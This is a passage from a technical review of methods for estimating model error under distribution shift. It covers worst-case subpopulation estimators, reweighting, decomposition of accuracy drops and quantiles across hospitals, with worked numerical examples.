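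The study of user prompts had mixed results. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training and evaluation data. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which is near 1 for similar collections of text and near 0 for very different ones.

| Shift | Average similarity | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
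| Later months | 0.54 | 44% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% |
| Other locations | 0.05 | 88% |

As the gap between training and test months grew, prompts became less similar and models lost more often. This pattern did not hold across types of shift. Prompts differed least between user groups, yet models lost about twice as often there as they did over time. The test design may explain part of this, because in the tests over time the competing model trained on all months up to the test month, including those the first model had trained on. The two therefore had more in common than models trained on separate user groups.

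Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether larger shifts bring larger losses of accuracy. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside sites differed greatly from the original data, but the model did substantially worse at only one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also describes harmless shifts, in income and hospital readmission data, and proposes estimating the loss of accuracy directly, with a measure of shift as a preliminary check. By contrast, *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that the errors of climate emulators, which imitate slower climate simulations, mostly rose with the size of the shift. The correlation was 0.57 in the northern mid-latitudes, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and 0.21 for emulators trained on September to November.

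When the set of shifts is unrestricted, a radius cannot separate dangerous shifts from harmless ones, and even a small shift may be dangerous. Defining shifts over named variables doesn't solve the problem, because two changes in testing policy can be the same size in log-odds and have opposite effects on the model's performance.

### A limit on harm instead of a forecast

Defenders of distances can reply that a budget is meant to limit the harm, not to predict it. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a case moves, then

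E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + L × W(P, Q)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. A large shift that does no harm is consistent with this inequality. Li, Mao and colleagues prove a similar bound for the excess loss of a model trained in the ordinary way, and give an example in which the loss really does grow in proportion to the distance, so no better general bound is possible.

This is a good defense of worst-case sets, but it works only if the distance covers everything the loss depends on, including labels. The traffic distances compare single readings and ignore their order. A road with 10, 20, 30 and 40 vehicles in successive periods is at distance zero from one with 40, 30, 20 and 10, but a forecaster could still do better on one than on the other. Measures of how prompts or images look have the same limitation when the correct answers can change.

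The limit also holds only while the shift stays within the budget. Long and colleagues used 1,000 clean photographs to calibrate a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. They wanted the set to contain the right label at least 90% of the time, in at least 90% of repeated calibrations. Their budget let every score (one minus the probability the classifier gives the right label) move by up to 0.002, and 2% of the scores take any value. They then added noise, motion blur or fog at five severities.

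With no allowance for shift, the sets contained the right label 87% of the time under the mildest noise and 50% under the strongest. The most robust method that still gave usable sets met the target at the two lowest severities for all three corruptions, but missed it at higher severities. The stronger corruptions had moved the scores outside the budget, where the method's theorem doesn't apply. A larger budget would have covered more of these shifts, but allowing each score to move further made the sets grow steeply towards including all 1,000 labels.

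In this experiment, greater severity did cause more harm, probably because each step made the same images harder to recognize. In the same paper's driving test, a change of city had almost no effect. The researchers calibrated a simple predictor of vehicle positions in Boston and tested it in Singapore, and 90% of its errors were below 23.9 meters in one city and 23.7 meters in the other. Someone who set the budget by how different the two cities look would have allowed for a large shift that barely changed this predictor's error.

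## Whether a worst case can be estimated from one dataset

After choosing a budget, the evaluator has to estimate the worst loss within it from a finite test set. An average loss is easy to estimate. With 10,000 patients and a 10% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.4% to 10.6%.

A worst case over subpopulations depends on the conditional risk, which is the model's expected loss given a set of attributes and can't be observed directly. The test set may contain one 71-year-old woman with diabetes and a particular blood pressure, and her result shows only whether the model was right about her. The evaluator therefore has to fit a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes, and errors in that model affect the estimated worst case.

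The maximum of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the patients in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 100 patients from each group. The highest measured error rate among the groups will be about 16% by chance alone. If the evaluator picks the worst group using half of the patients and measures its error rate on the other half, the expected result is 10%.

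This probably explains why Thams and colleagues overestimated the damage in their face-image experiment when an optimizer chose the shifts by maximizing the reweighted loss. The same images were used both to search for a shift and to measure its effect. When the second-order approximation chose the shifts instead, reweighting was as accurate as the approximation, with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points.

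### Cases the data lack

Reweighting cannot add cases that are missing from the data, but this limit can be hard to notice because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose a hospital never orders a certain test for children. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' method, the worst subpopulation will contain no tested children, however small it is. A parametric shift doesn't help, because the log-odds of an event with probability zero are minus infinity, and adding a finite number doesn't change them. A fitted model can still predict a loss for tested children, but the prediction is an extrapolation.

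A dataset can also lack cases that are possible in the population it was drawn from. Suppose blood pressure is normally distributed and its average rises by three standard deviations. About 16% of the new patients would be more than four standard deviations above the old average. In the original population, 1 patient in 31,600 has blood pressure that high, so a sample of 10,000 probably contains none.

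### Fitting the risk and correcting it

Li and colleagues estimate the worst-subpopulation risk in two stages:

1. Split the test data into parts and set one aside. On the rest, fit a model μ̂(Z) that predicts the loss from the attributes Z, and find the cutoff q̂ that a fraction α of the predictions exceed.
2. On the part set aside, calculate the average of the highest α share of predictions, using the dual formula for W(α).
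3. Add a correction, the average of (ℓ − μ̂(Z)) / α over the cases whose prediction exceeds q̂, counting all other cases as zero.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The correction accounts for how errors in μ̂ change the tail average. To a first approximation, the tail average is too high by the average of μ̂ − μ among the selected cases. Although μ is unknown, the actual losses equal it on average, so the evaluator can estimate this error by averaging the predicted minus actual losses over the same cases.

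In an invented example with 10,000 patients and α = 0.05, the fitted model selects 250 patients from the half set aside. Their predicted error averages 34%, but the model under evaluation is wrong on 27% of them, so a correction of −7 points lowers the estimate to 27%. If swapping the halves gives 31%, the final estimate is the average of the two, 29%.

The corrected estimate is therefore almost exactly the actual average loss of the held-out cases that the fitted model ranks as riskiest. These cases form a real subpopulation of size α, so their expected loss can't exceed that of the worst subpopulation of that size. Apart from sampling error, a fitted model that ranks patients badly can only make the estimate too low, which makes the evaluated model look safer than it is. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this can happen when fitting methods that favor smooth functions average away small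 pockets of high loss.

Under certain conditions, Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, with

σ̂² = Var[(μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊] / α² + Var[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂} (ℓ − μ̂(Z))] / α²

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The main condition is that the largest error of μ̂ over all values of Z and the error of the cutoff both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). This is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate of an ordinary average, so it allows flexible machine-learning methods. The slower rate is enough because only patients whose risk is near the cutoff can be misplaced. If the model's errors are at most ε, the share of misplaced patients is roughly proportional to ε, and each mistake adds at most about 2ε, so the total shortfall is of order ε². When ε is below n^(−1/3), the shortfall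 is below n^(−2/3), which becomes negligible beside the sampling error.

An evaluator cannot check this condition on real data, because that would require knowing the true conditional risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if the fitted model converges too slowly, the estimate may still approach the right answer but the interval may be wrong. If the model never converges to the true risk, the estimate may not approach the right answer either.

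Li and colleagues ran a simulation with a single attribute, α = 0.3 and between 1,000 and 256,000 cases. The estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the sample grew. Judging by their notation, they used the uncorrected estimator. They did not measure how often a 95% interval contains the true value.

### Why small subpopulations give wide intervals

With 10,000 cases and α = 0.05, about 500 cases determine the estimate. The variance formula divides by α², but only a fraction α of the cases contribute to it, so the variance grows roughly as 1/α. If the error in the worst subpopulation is p, the standard error is at least √(p(1 − p)/(αn)). For p = 30%:

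| Subpopulation size | Cases that count | 95% margin, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.05 | 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 0.01 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

A margin of one point at α = 0.05 would require at least 161,000 cases.

Rare outcomes make the worst case harder to estimate. The evaluation data for the sepsis models had 10,000 patients, of whom about 210 would have had sepsis at the stated prevalence. Because the method kept disease status fixed, a subpopulation of size 0.1 (1,000 patients) would include only about 21 with sepsis. A subpopulation that size is large enough to estimate accuracy, which depends mostly on the 979 patients without sepsis, but 21 cases are far too few to estimate how often the model would miss the disease.

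The error bars in Li and colleagues' warfarin and satellite studies come from 50 runs with different random seeds on the same data. They show how much the estimate depends on random choices in the procedure, but not how much it would change with another sample. At α = 5%, the warfarin estimates are based on at most about 240 patients.

### The dispute over the cutoff

Subbaswamy and colleagues use nearly the same estimator, and Li and colleagues say that it is not debiased. Both groups start from the dual expression

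T(μ, η) = η + (1/α) E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]

Li and colleagues fit μ on one part of the data and recompute the best cutoff η on the held-out part. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit both on the first part and keep that cutoff. Li and colleagues argue that keeping the cutoff makes it a separate fitted quantity whose error needs its own correction, which Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator lacks.

The objection can be tested by differentiating. Raising η by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second in proportion to the share of cases above the cutoff:

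dT/dη = 1 − P(μ(Z) > η)/α

A fraction α of the cases have a conditional risk above the true cutoff, so the derivative there is zero. The correction for errors in μ doesn't change this. When μ is right, the correction averages zero at every cutoff, because actual losses average out to the conditional risk. A small error in the cutoff therefore has no first-order effect and needs no correction.

For example, suppose the conditional risk is spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and α = 0.05. The true cutoff is 38% and the worst-case risk is 39%. A cutoff of 37% gives a worst-case risk of 39.25%, and a cutoff of 37.5% gives 39.06%, so halving the error in the cutoff reduces the resulting error in the worst-case risk to a quarter.

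The same calculation works for Subbaswamy and colleagues' separate cutoffs, because at every value of the fixed variables a fraction α of the cases lies above the cutoff. Their appendix includes this step. Subbaswamy and colleagues are therefore right on the main point in dispute, and their estimator is debiased to first order. Li and colleagues also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which is about differentiating a maximum, although T no longer involves an optimization. But (x)₊ is the maximum of x and 0, and the derivative is easy to find without the theorem.

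A zero derivative doesn't determine the size of the remaining error. The standard theorem on debiased estimation requires an expression that is twice differentiable. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not, and they replace that step with their own argument, which works only if few cases lie very close to the cutoff. They assume that the conditional risk has a positive density there, but this doesn't limit how high the density can be. Li and colleagues instead assume that the density is bounded.

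The difference matters most when the attributes take only a few values. In the running example, 80% of patients have a conditional risk of 5% and the other 20% have a risk of 30%. With α = 0.4, the true cutoff is 5% and the worst-case risk is 17.5%. A cutoff of 6% gives an estimate of 18%, and a cutoff of 4% gives 19%. The estimate, as a function of the cutoff, has a corner at its minimum, so errors in the cutoff have a first-order effect on it. Recomputing the cutoff on the held-out data gives 17.5% if the estimated group risks are correct.

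The sepsis study had this problem because a test order is a yes-or-no variable. Subbaswamy and colleagues smoothed the corner by adding a random number between 0 and 0.00001 to each fitted risk, which they prove changes the worst-case risk by at most 0.00001. However, the minimum is smooth only over a range about that wide, so a less accurate cutoff can still cause a first-order error. This error would make the estimated loss too high, which is the safer direction. Li and colleagues' approach avoids the problem when there is one cutoff to find, but re-estimating a whole function of age on the held-out data would risk overfitting.

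It is unclear whether Subbaswamy and colleagues have replied. A simulation with known conditional risks would be more useful than further argument about the proof, because it could compare how often each method's intervals contain the true value.

### Reweighting against the second-order method

A parametric shift doesn't require a tail average, but after reweighting the estimate can still depend on few cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, n divided by the average squared weight. For a subpopulation of size α it is αn, which was 500 cases in the earlier example. Doubling group B's share from 20% to 40% reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 8,000. Shifting the average of a normally distributed measurement by δ standard deviations reduces it to n × exp(−δ²). With the same 10,000 cases, that is about 3,700 for δ = 1, 180 for δ = 2 and only one for δ = 3.

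Thams and colleagues calculate both methods' variances for a simple case. The measurement X has mean 0 and variance 1, the shift raises its mean to δ, and the loss is X itself:

variance of reweighting = [exp(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ²] / n

variance of the second-order method = [1 + 5δ² + (15/4)δ⁴] / n

For large shifts δ, the variance of the reweighting estimate grows like δ² exp(δ²), while that of the other estimate grows like δ⁴. Reweighting has a slightly lower variance at δ = 0.5, but at δ = 3 its variance is more than 850 times as high.

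This comparison favors the second-order method because the true loss is a linear function of δ, so the approximation has no error of its own. Suppose instead that a model is wrong on every patient whose measurement is more than two standard deviations above the original average. Its error rate is 2.3% before the shift. With 10,000 patients, the results would be:

| Shift in the average | True error | Standard error of reweighting | Second-order estimate, on average | Its standard error |
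|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.2 points | 13.1% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 50.0% | 7.3 points | 34.7% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 84.1% | 90 points | 67.1% | 4.6 points |

Reweighting is typically closer to the true error at shifts of 1 and 2, and the second-order method is closer at 3. More data would make reweighting more accurate but would not change the second-order method's approximation error. The second-order method's small standard error is misleading at a shift of 3, where a 95% interval built from it would usually miss the true error.

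Simulations by Thams and colleagues show the same trade-off. When the log-odds of ordering a test shifted, reweighting stayed close to the true loss, while the second-order approximation moved further from it as the shift grew. When average age shifted, the reweighted estimates became extremely variable. In another simulation, capping the largest weights made the estimates less variable but moved them further from the truth. When the data came from a nonlinear model, reweighting, capped reweighting and the second-order approximation all underestimated the loss. An evaluator should therefore prefer reweighting for yes-or-no variables and be suspicious of any estimate for a large shift in a continuous measurement.

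### Whether fewer variables make estimation easier

Interpretable sets of shifts usually involve fewer variables than unrestricted ones, so the worst case over them should be easier to estimate. This argument is strongest for training. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models against worst-case subpopulations. Li and colleagues report that the error of this approach is of order n^(−1/d) for n examples and d attributes. With ten attributes, halving the error would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much data. In evaluation, the number of attributes affects the estimate only through the error of the fitted conditional risk.

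But that error also depends on the number of attributes. By a standard result in statistics, the error in fitting a function of d continuous variables that has s derivatives cannot in general shrink faster than n^(−s/(2s+d)). This rate is faster than n^(−1/3) only if s is greater than d. With one continuous attribute, a function with two derivatives is smooth enough. With ten attributes, the function needs more than ten derivatives, unless it has some simpler structure that the fitting method can exploit. The sepsis study had only one continuous attribute, age. The warfarin study used every feature, so its intervals need much stronger assumptions.

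An unrestricted set of shifts can be the easiest to estimate, because the conditional risk is the observed loss and nothing has to be fitted. A few broad groups are also easy, because the conditional risk is an average within each group. Estimation is hard when Z contains many continuous attributes but not the label. Restricting the set to named variables therefore makes estimation easier only if the variables are few or coarse.

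A short list of transformed inputs also avoids the fitting problem, because every condition uses the whole test set. With 10,000 cases and a right-or-wrong loss, the estimates for all eight conditions on a list are within 1.7 percentage points of the true values, with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 conditions, the margin is 2.3 points.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

The n^(−1/3) condition is about what happens as data accumulate, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a particular test set. Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold at any sample size. One depends on the attributes only through how well the fitted model predicts losses on new data, so it can apply even when Z is a text description and the fitted model is a large neural network. But it has a term proportional to n^(−1/4)/α. For 10,000 cases split into two parts, with α = 0.05, a loss between 0 and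 1 and 95% confidence, this term is about 8 times an unspecified constant, so the bound is informative only if that constant is below about 0.12.

Recent results for reweighted data also become weak when the weights are large. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers choosing one decision rule from m candidates using noisy estimates of their risk. With bounded weights and losses, its bound on the excess risk goes to zero if log m grows more slowly than the sample size n, so adding candidates loosens the bound only slightly. However, large weights may require larger samples. The result assumes the weights are known, and the paper leaves a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights to future work.

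*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives bounds that depend on the sum of the squared weights, which also determines the effective sample size. Its bound for a sample size fixed in advance is tighter than its bound for all sample sizes at once. An evaluator who keeps adding patients until the result looks good can rely only on the looser bound.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies a certified limit on the model's sensitivity by a Wasserstein radius, so it needs no weights. Sampling error enters only through the radius, which has to be a confidence bound on the distance between distributions. The error in estimating that distance from n samples shrinks slowly in high dimensions, at order n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is greater than 2. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which an evaluator cannot check with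 data from before the shift.

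## Whether the chosen set contains the shifts that occur

The main objection to interpretable sets is that a low worst-case risk is reassuring only about changes someone thought to include. The sepsis and X-ray scanner studies compared their estimates with real data, but the researchers already knew what had changed, so these comparisons don't answer the objection.

The usual reply is that an unrestricted set contains the real shift but also many that will never happen, so its bound may not help anyone decide. In *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) likewise consider it important to restrict the kinds of shift, because arbitrary shifts can overturn any statistical finding.

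For the same clinic, a restricted set of shifts can understate the model's error while an unrestricted set overstates it. Suppose the model from the running example moves to a clinic where 40% of patients are in group B, and older equipment raises the error rate from 5% to 8% in group A and from 30% to 36% in group B. The model's error is then 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 36% = 19.2%. An evaluation that varied only group B's share, up to 40%, gave a worst case of 15%. An unrestricted set just large enough to contain the new clinic has a KL budget of 0.113 and a worst case of 27%. A manager who tolerates 17% error would wrongly approve the model based on the 15% figure, and one who tolerates 20% would wrongly reject it based on the 27% figure.

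### Why changing only the inputs is not enough

Let μ_P(X) be the conditional risk in the original population and μ_Q(X) the conditional risk in the new one. The expected loss in the new population is

E_Q[ℓ] = E_Q[μ_P(X)] + E_Q[μ_Q(X) − μ_P(X)]

If the set contains only shifts in the input distribution, the evaluation varies the first term and assumes that the second is zero. The original data contain no information about μ_Q, so the second term can't be estimated from them, even with a larger sample or a better estimator.

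Unlabeled data from the new setting don't reveal it either. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that two populations can have identical inputs and arbitrarily different labels. For example, suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient is healthy. If 10% of these patients are sick at one hospital and 40% at another, the model's error rate on them is four times as high at the second, even if every recorded input is the same.

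An evaluator can include a change in the labels in the set. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of disease would raise the 10% to 23%. Reweighting the labeled cases would then give the model's new error. But it is hard to know for which patients the relation might change, and by how much.

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise for evaluators who have unlabeled data from the new setting. They call it a sparse joint shift: the label and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the other features, given those, stays fixed. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at every hospital. If half the patients at a new hospital have the symptom, the share p who are sick satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%. If the symptom were equally common in sick and healthy patients, evaluators could not estimate p from its frequency.

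The general condition for a unique answer is similar. The features that don't shift must be distributed differently enough for each label. This condition fails if more than half of all the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But if the disease caused the symptom more often at the new hospital, the equation would still give an answer, and it would be wrong.

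### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Once labels arrive from the new setting, an evaluator can measure how much each kind of shift contributed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing conditional risks on a shared population S, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both settings. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new densities of the inputs, the density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The change in loss is the sum of three parts:

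| Part | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P] | Hard cases from the old data become more common |
| Changed relation | E_S[μ_Q − μ_P] | Loss changes for cases with the same inputs |
| Unfamiliar cases | E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q] | The model meets cases that were rare or absent |

For the clinic with the older equipment, S is 72% group A and 28% group B. The error on S is 12% with the old error rates and 15.8% with the new ones. The 9.2-point increase therefore consists of 2.0 points from familiar cases, 3.8 from the changed relation and 3.4 from the remaining change in mix. When there are many features, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

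Their main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it in Maryland, where it was 61%. The decomposition attributed 0.8 points of the drop to familiar cases, 6.3 to a changed relation and 1.4 to unfamiliar cases, with standard errors of about a point or less.

The researchers knew this diagnosis was right because they had created the problem by withholding each person's education from the model. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people who looked identical in the remaining columns had different chances of having a job. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on data from West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

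The same difference between two states can thus be a changed relation or a changed mix, depending on which variables the data contain. If the data include education, an evaluator can test the model under shifts in the distribution of education and may see the problem in advance. This is a good reason to collect more variables before debating the shape of the uncertainty set.

Cai and colleagues also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The decomposition attributed 17.2 points of the 17.4-point drop in performance to unfamiliar cases and almost none to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Although only the inputs had shifted, a set of shifts built by reweighting the training data would not have included this one, because nobody in that data was over 25.

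The decomposition requires labels from both settings, so it can diagnose a failure but not predict one. It also needs some overlap between the two populations and a loss that is an average over cases, which rules out F1.

### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, a changed relation between inputs and label accounted for more than half of the drop. (Their introduction instead says that it was the primary cause in 80%.)

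They also tested 22 training methods on seven selected shifts, with 200 configurations of each method. The last column below shows how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the old one, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
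| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

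In the first five rows, the old data were a poor guide to which model would do better in the new place. The last row is an artificial shift, made by changing the mix of ages within California.

This is strong evidence against relying on input shifts alone when a model moves to a new place. It is weaker evidence about shifts in general, because the 169 pairs include only large drops in accuracy. The one shift over time in the table came mostly from changed inputs. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes may therefore be a smaller risk for a hospital concerned about next year's patients than for one that sells its model abroad, although one example can't establish that.

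Demographic groups within one dataset also seem to differ less. For each of five popular benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Its error was close to that of the best model for the smaller group, so the relation between inputs and outcome was largely the same in both. Subpopulation methods assume this when they hold the conditional risk fixed, and the assumption looks much safer when the mix of people in one place changes than when the model is used in a different place.

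Missing variables can explain a large part of the changed relations. Adding one census variable, ENG, which records how well a person speaks English, reduced the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. It raised accuracy in California only from 81.7% to 81.8%, so someone with data only from California would have seen almost no reason to collect it.

Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be less common for images and text, because pixels and words usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label. Cai and colleagues' results on satellite images support this. They used the features an ordinary network had learned to decompose its drop in accuracy from images taken before 2013 to images taken from 2016 onwards. Familiar cases accounted for 2.8 points of the drop, unfamiliar cases for 4.6, and a changed relation for almost none. Training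 another network to make its features look alike in both periods did not improve accuracy on the later images. It moved the loss to a changed relation between features and labels, which accounted for 5.3 points.

The replicated studies in *Beyond Reweighting* were more encouraging, because shifts in the inputs bounded shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Liu and colleagues advise collecting a small labeled sample from the new setting, which is good advice if that setting already exists.

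### Reproducing each change separately

When a model is already in use, engineers may know that part of a shift comes from their own software. After reweighting failed on their simulated database fault, Leest and colleagues tested the opposite assumption, that only the recorded features had changed and the labels had stayed the same. The resulting F1 estimates had an average error of 0.05 for the database fault and 0.41 for a real change in behavior. When both happened together, the error was 0.36 under this assumption, 0.11 with reweighting, and 0.06 when assuming that nothing had changed.

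Their own method reproduces the two kinds of change separately:

1. Reproduce the known software faults on older, labeled data. If 60% of ages are now missing, delete 60% of the ages in the old data and fill the gaps as the live system does.
2. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their original labels.

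On the music-streaming data with missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues then followed the churn model, which predicts which users will leave, over twelve weeks, with five simulated faults and a 37-day wait for labels. Their estimates were closer on average than those from reweighting, but missed a sharp deterioration in week 8. It occurred even without the simulated faults, as the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers did not establish why. One possible explanation is that the relation between the recorded variables and leaving changed, since the reweighting step assumes that this relation is stable.

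This failure matters for worst-case evaluation because it happened under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers knew about every software fault they had introduced and had current data on the users. An evaluator working before deployment has neither advantage and must include the dangerous change in the set without having seen any sign of it.

### When data identify the risk only partially

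Data from several settings can reveal part of how the relation changes. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a linear model in which each setting adds a shift A to the inputs. The underlying coefficients β* are the same in every setting, but unrecorded causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome, in which case an ordinary regression on data from one setting would not recover β*.

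For a fixed linear model with coefficients β and squared-error loss, their formula for the worst-case risk (which they call the robust risk) can be rearranged as

worst-case risk = risk in the original setting + (β* − β)ᵀ M (β* − β)

The budget matrix M limits the average of AAᵀ, and therefore both the direction and the size of the shifts. The evaluator can estimate the first term from the original data, but the second term depends on β*.

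For example, suppose a model with one input has a coefficient of 1 and a squared error of 4. A budget of M = 9 allows the input to move by 3 units. At a second hospital, the input is 2 units higher on average and the outcome is 1.2 higher. The true coefficient must be 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, so the worst-case risk is 4 + 0.4² × 9 = 5.44.

Without the second hospital, experts might know only that β* is between 0 and 1.5. The worst-case risk could then be anything from 4 to 13. Kostin and colleagues propose taking the largest value over every β* consistent with the data, here 13. The evaluator can calculate this bound even when the data can't determine the worst-case risk. But the bound depends heavily on the experts' range, and would be infinite if β* could be any number.

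With several inputs, the hospitals in the data have to differ in the same directions as future ones will. If they differ only in how much they test, the data can show the effect of further changes in testing, but not the effect of a new monitor. In experiments on gene-expression data, existing robust training methods fell further short of optimal as more of the test data came from unseen environments. A method that accounted for the partial identification generalized better.

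The bound would still mislead an evaluator if a new treatment changed the outcome directly, because the shifts in this model act only on the inputs. The bound also relies on the relation being linear.

### Shifts as many small random changes

Some statisticians think the worst case is the wrong target. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many shifts are the sum of numerous small, unintended changes that affect every part of the distribution. Their example is a team that repeats another team's study with the same protocol and still gets slightly different data. These changes aren't directed at a model's weak points, so they mostly cancel out.

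In their model, the population consists of many small cells, and an independent random factor raises or lowers the share of each. Suppose there are 100 equal cells and a trained model is wrong in ten of them. If the factors have a variance of 0.21, the new population typically has a KL divergence of about 0.1 from the old one. The standard deviation of the error is √(0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points, so the error usually stays between about 7% and 13%. The worst population at a similar distance has an error of 26%.

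Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann use this model to widen an ordinary confidence interval:

average loss ± 1.96 × δσ/√n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss, and δ measures the strength of the shift, with 1 meaning no shift. For 10,000 patients and a 10% error rate, the margin is 0.6 percentage points if δ is 1 and 2.9 if δ is 5. To estimate δ, the evaluator can compare the data with known averages for the target population, such as average age and income. The evaluator divides each difference by its standard error, squares the results, and averages them to estimate δ². The evaluator can also estimate δ from how much several methods disagree when they should all give the same answer.

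This model allows the relation between the inputs and the label to shift too, unlike a set that changes only the inputs. Under Jeong and Rothenhäusler's formula, the shift is larger for small groups and for groups whose outcomes are harder to predict. With δ = 5 in the running example, the error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in group A and 5.1 points in group B.

They give some evidence that real shifts behave this way. In data on gene activity in human tissues, the target was brain cortex, and its differences from several other tissues followed the normal distribution that the model predicts. They also used data from California and Puerto Rico to train models that predict income in other states. Their method gave each source a single weight, chosen to match the target state's mix of occupations. For Texas, adding some Puerto Rican data helped at first. As they added more,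 the error rose under equal weighting and under case-by-case reweighting, but stayed low under their method. For Washington, their method gave the Puerto Rican data a weight close to zero. These results support the method as a way to combine sources, but they don't test whether the widened intervals contain a model's later error.

The approach assumes that the recorded averages have shifted about as strongly, relative to their usual variation, as everything else, including the labels. A single large change, such as a hospital replacing its monitors, breaks this assumption. The patients' ages and incomes stay the same, so an evaluator who used them to estimate δ would get a value near 1 and report an interval that is far too narrow. Plots of the differences can show that the recorded features don't fit the random model, but nobody can check the labels this way before they arrive. The random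 model is also a poor choice when someone benefits from making the trained model fail, as with fraud.

### A high quantile over environments

Instead of modeling shifts, an evaluator with labeled data from many settings can report a high quantile of the risk across those settings, such as the error rate that the model stays below at 90% of hospitals. This covers changes in patient mix, equipment and treatment without anyone naming them, as long as they occur among the hospitals in the data.

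It does require many hospitals. If they are a random sample, the highest error rate among n of them is at least as high as the 90% quantile with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Reaching 95% confidence takes 29 hospitals for the 90% quantile and 59 for the 95% quantile, even if each hospital has enough patients to measure its error rate exactly.

The next hospital also has to resemble a random draw from the same group. A quantile from 29 teaching hospitals may be a poor estimate for a rural clinic, and one calculated before a new treatment arrives may be out of date afterwards. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% quantile doesn't measure how high the error is at the worst tenth of hospitals. Two models could both stay below 12% error at 90% of hospitals, while the first reached 13% at the rest and the second reached 60%.
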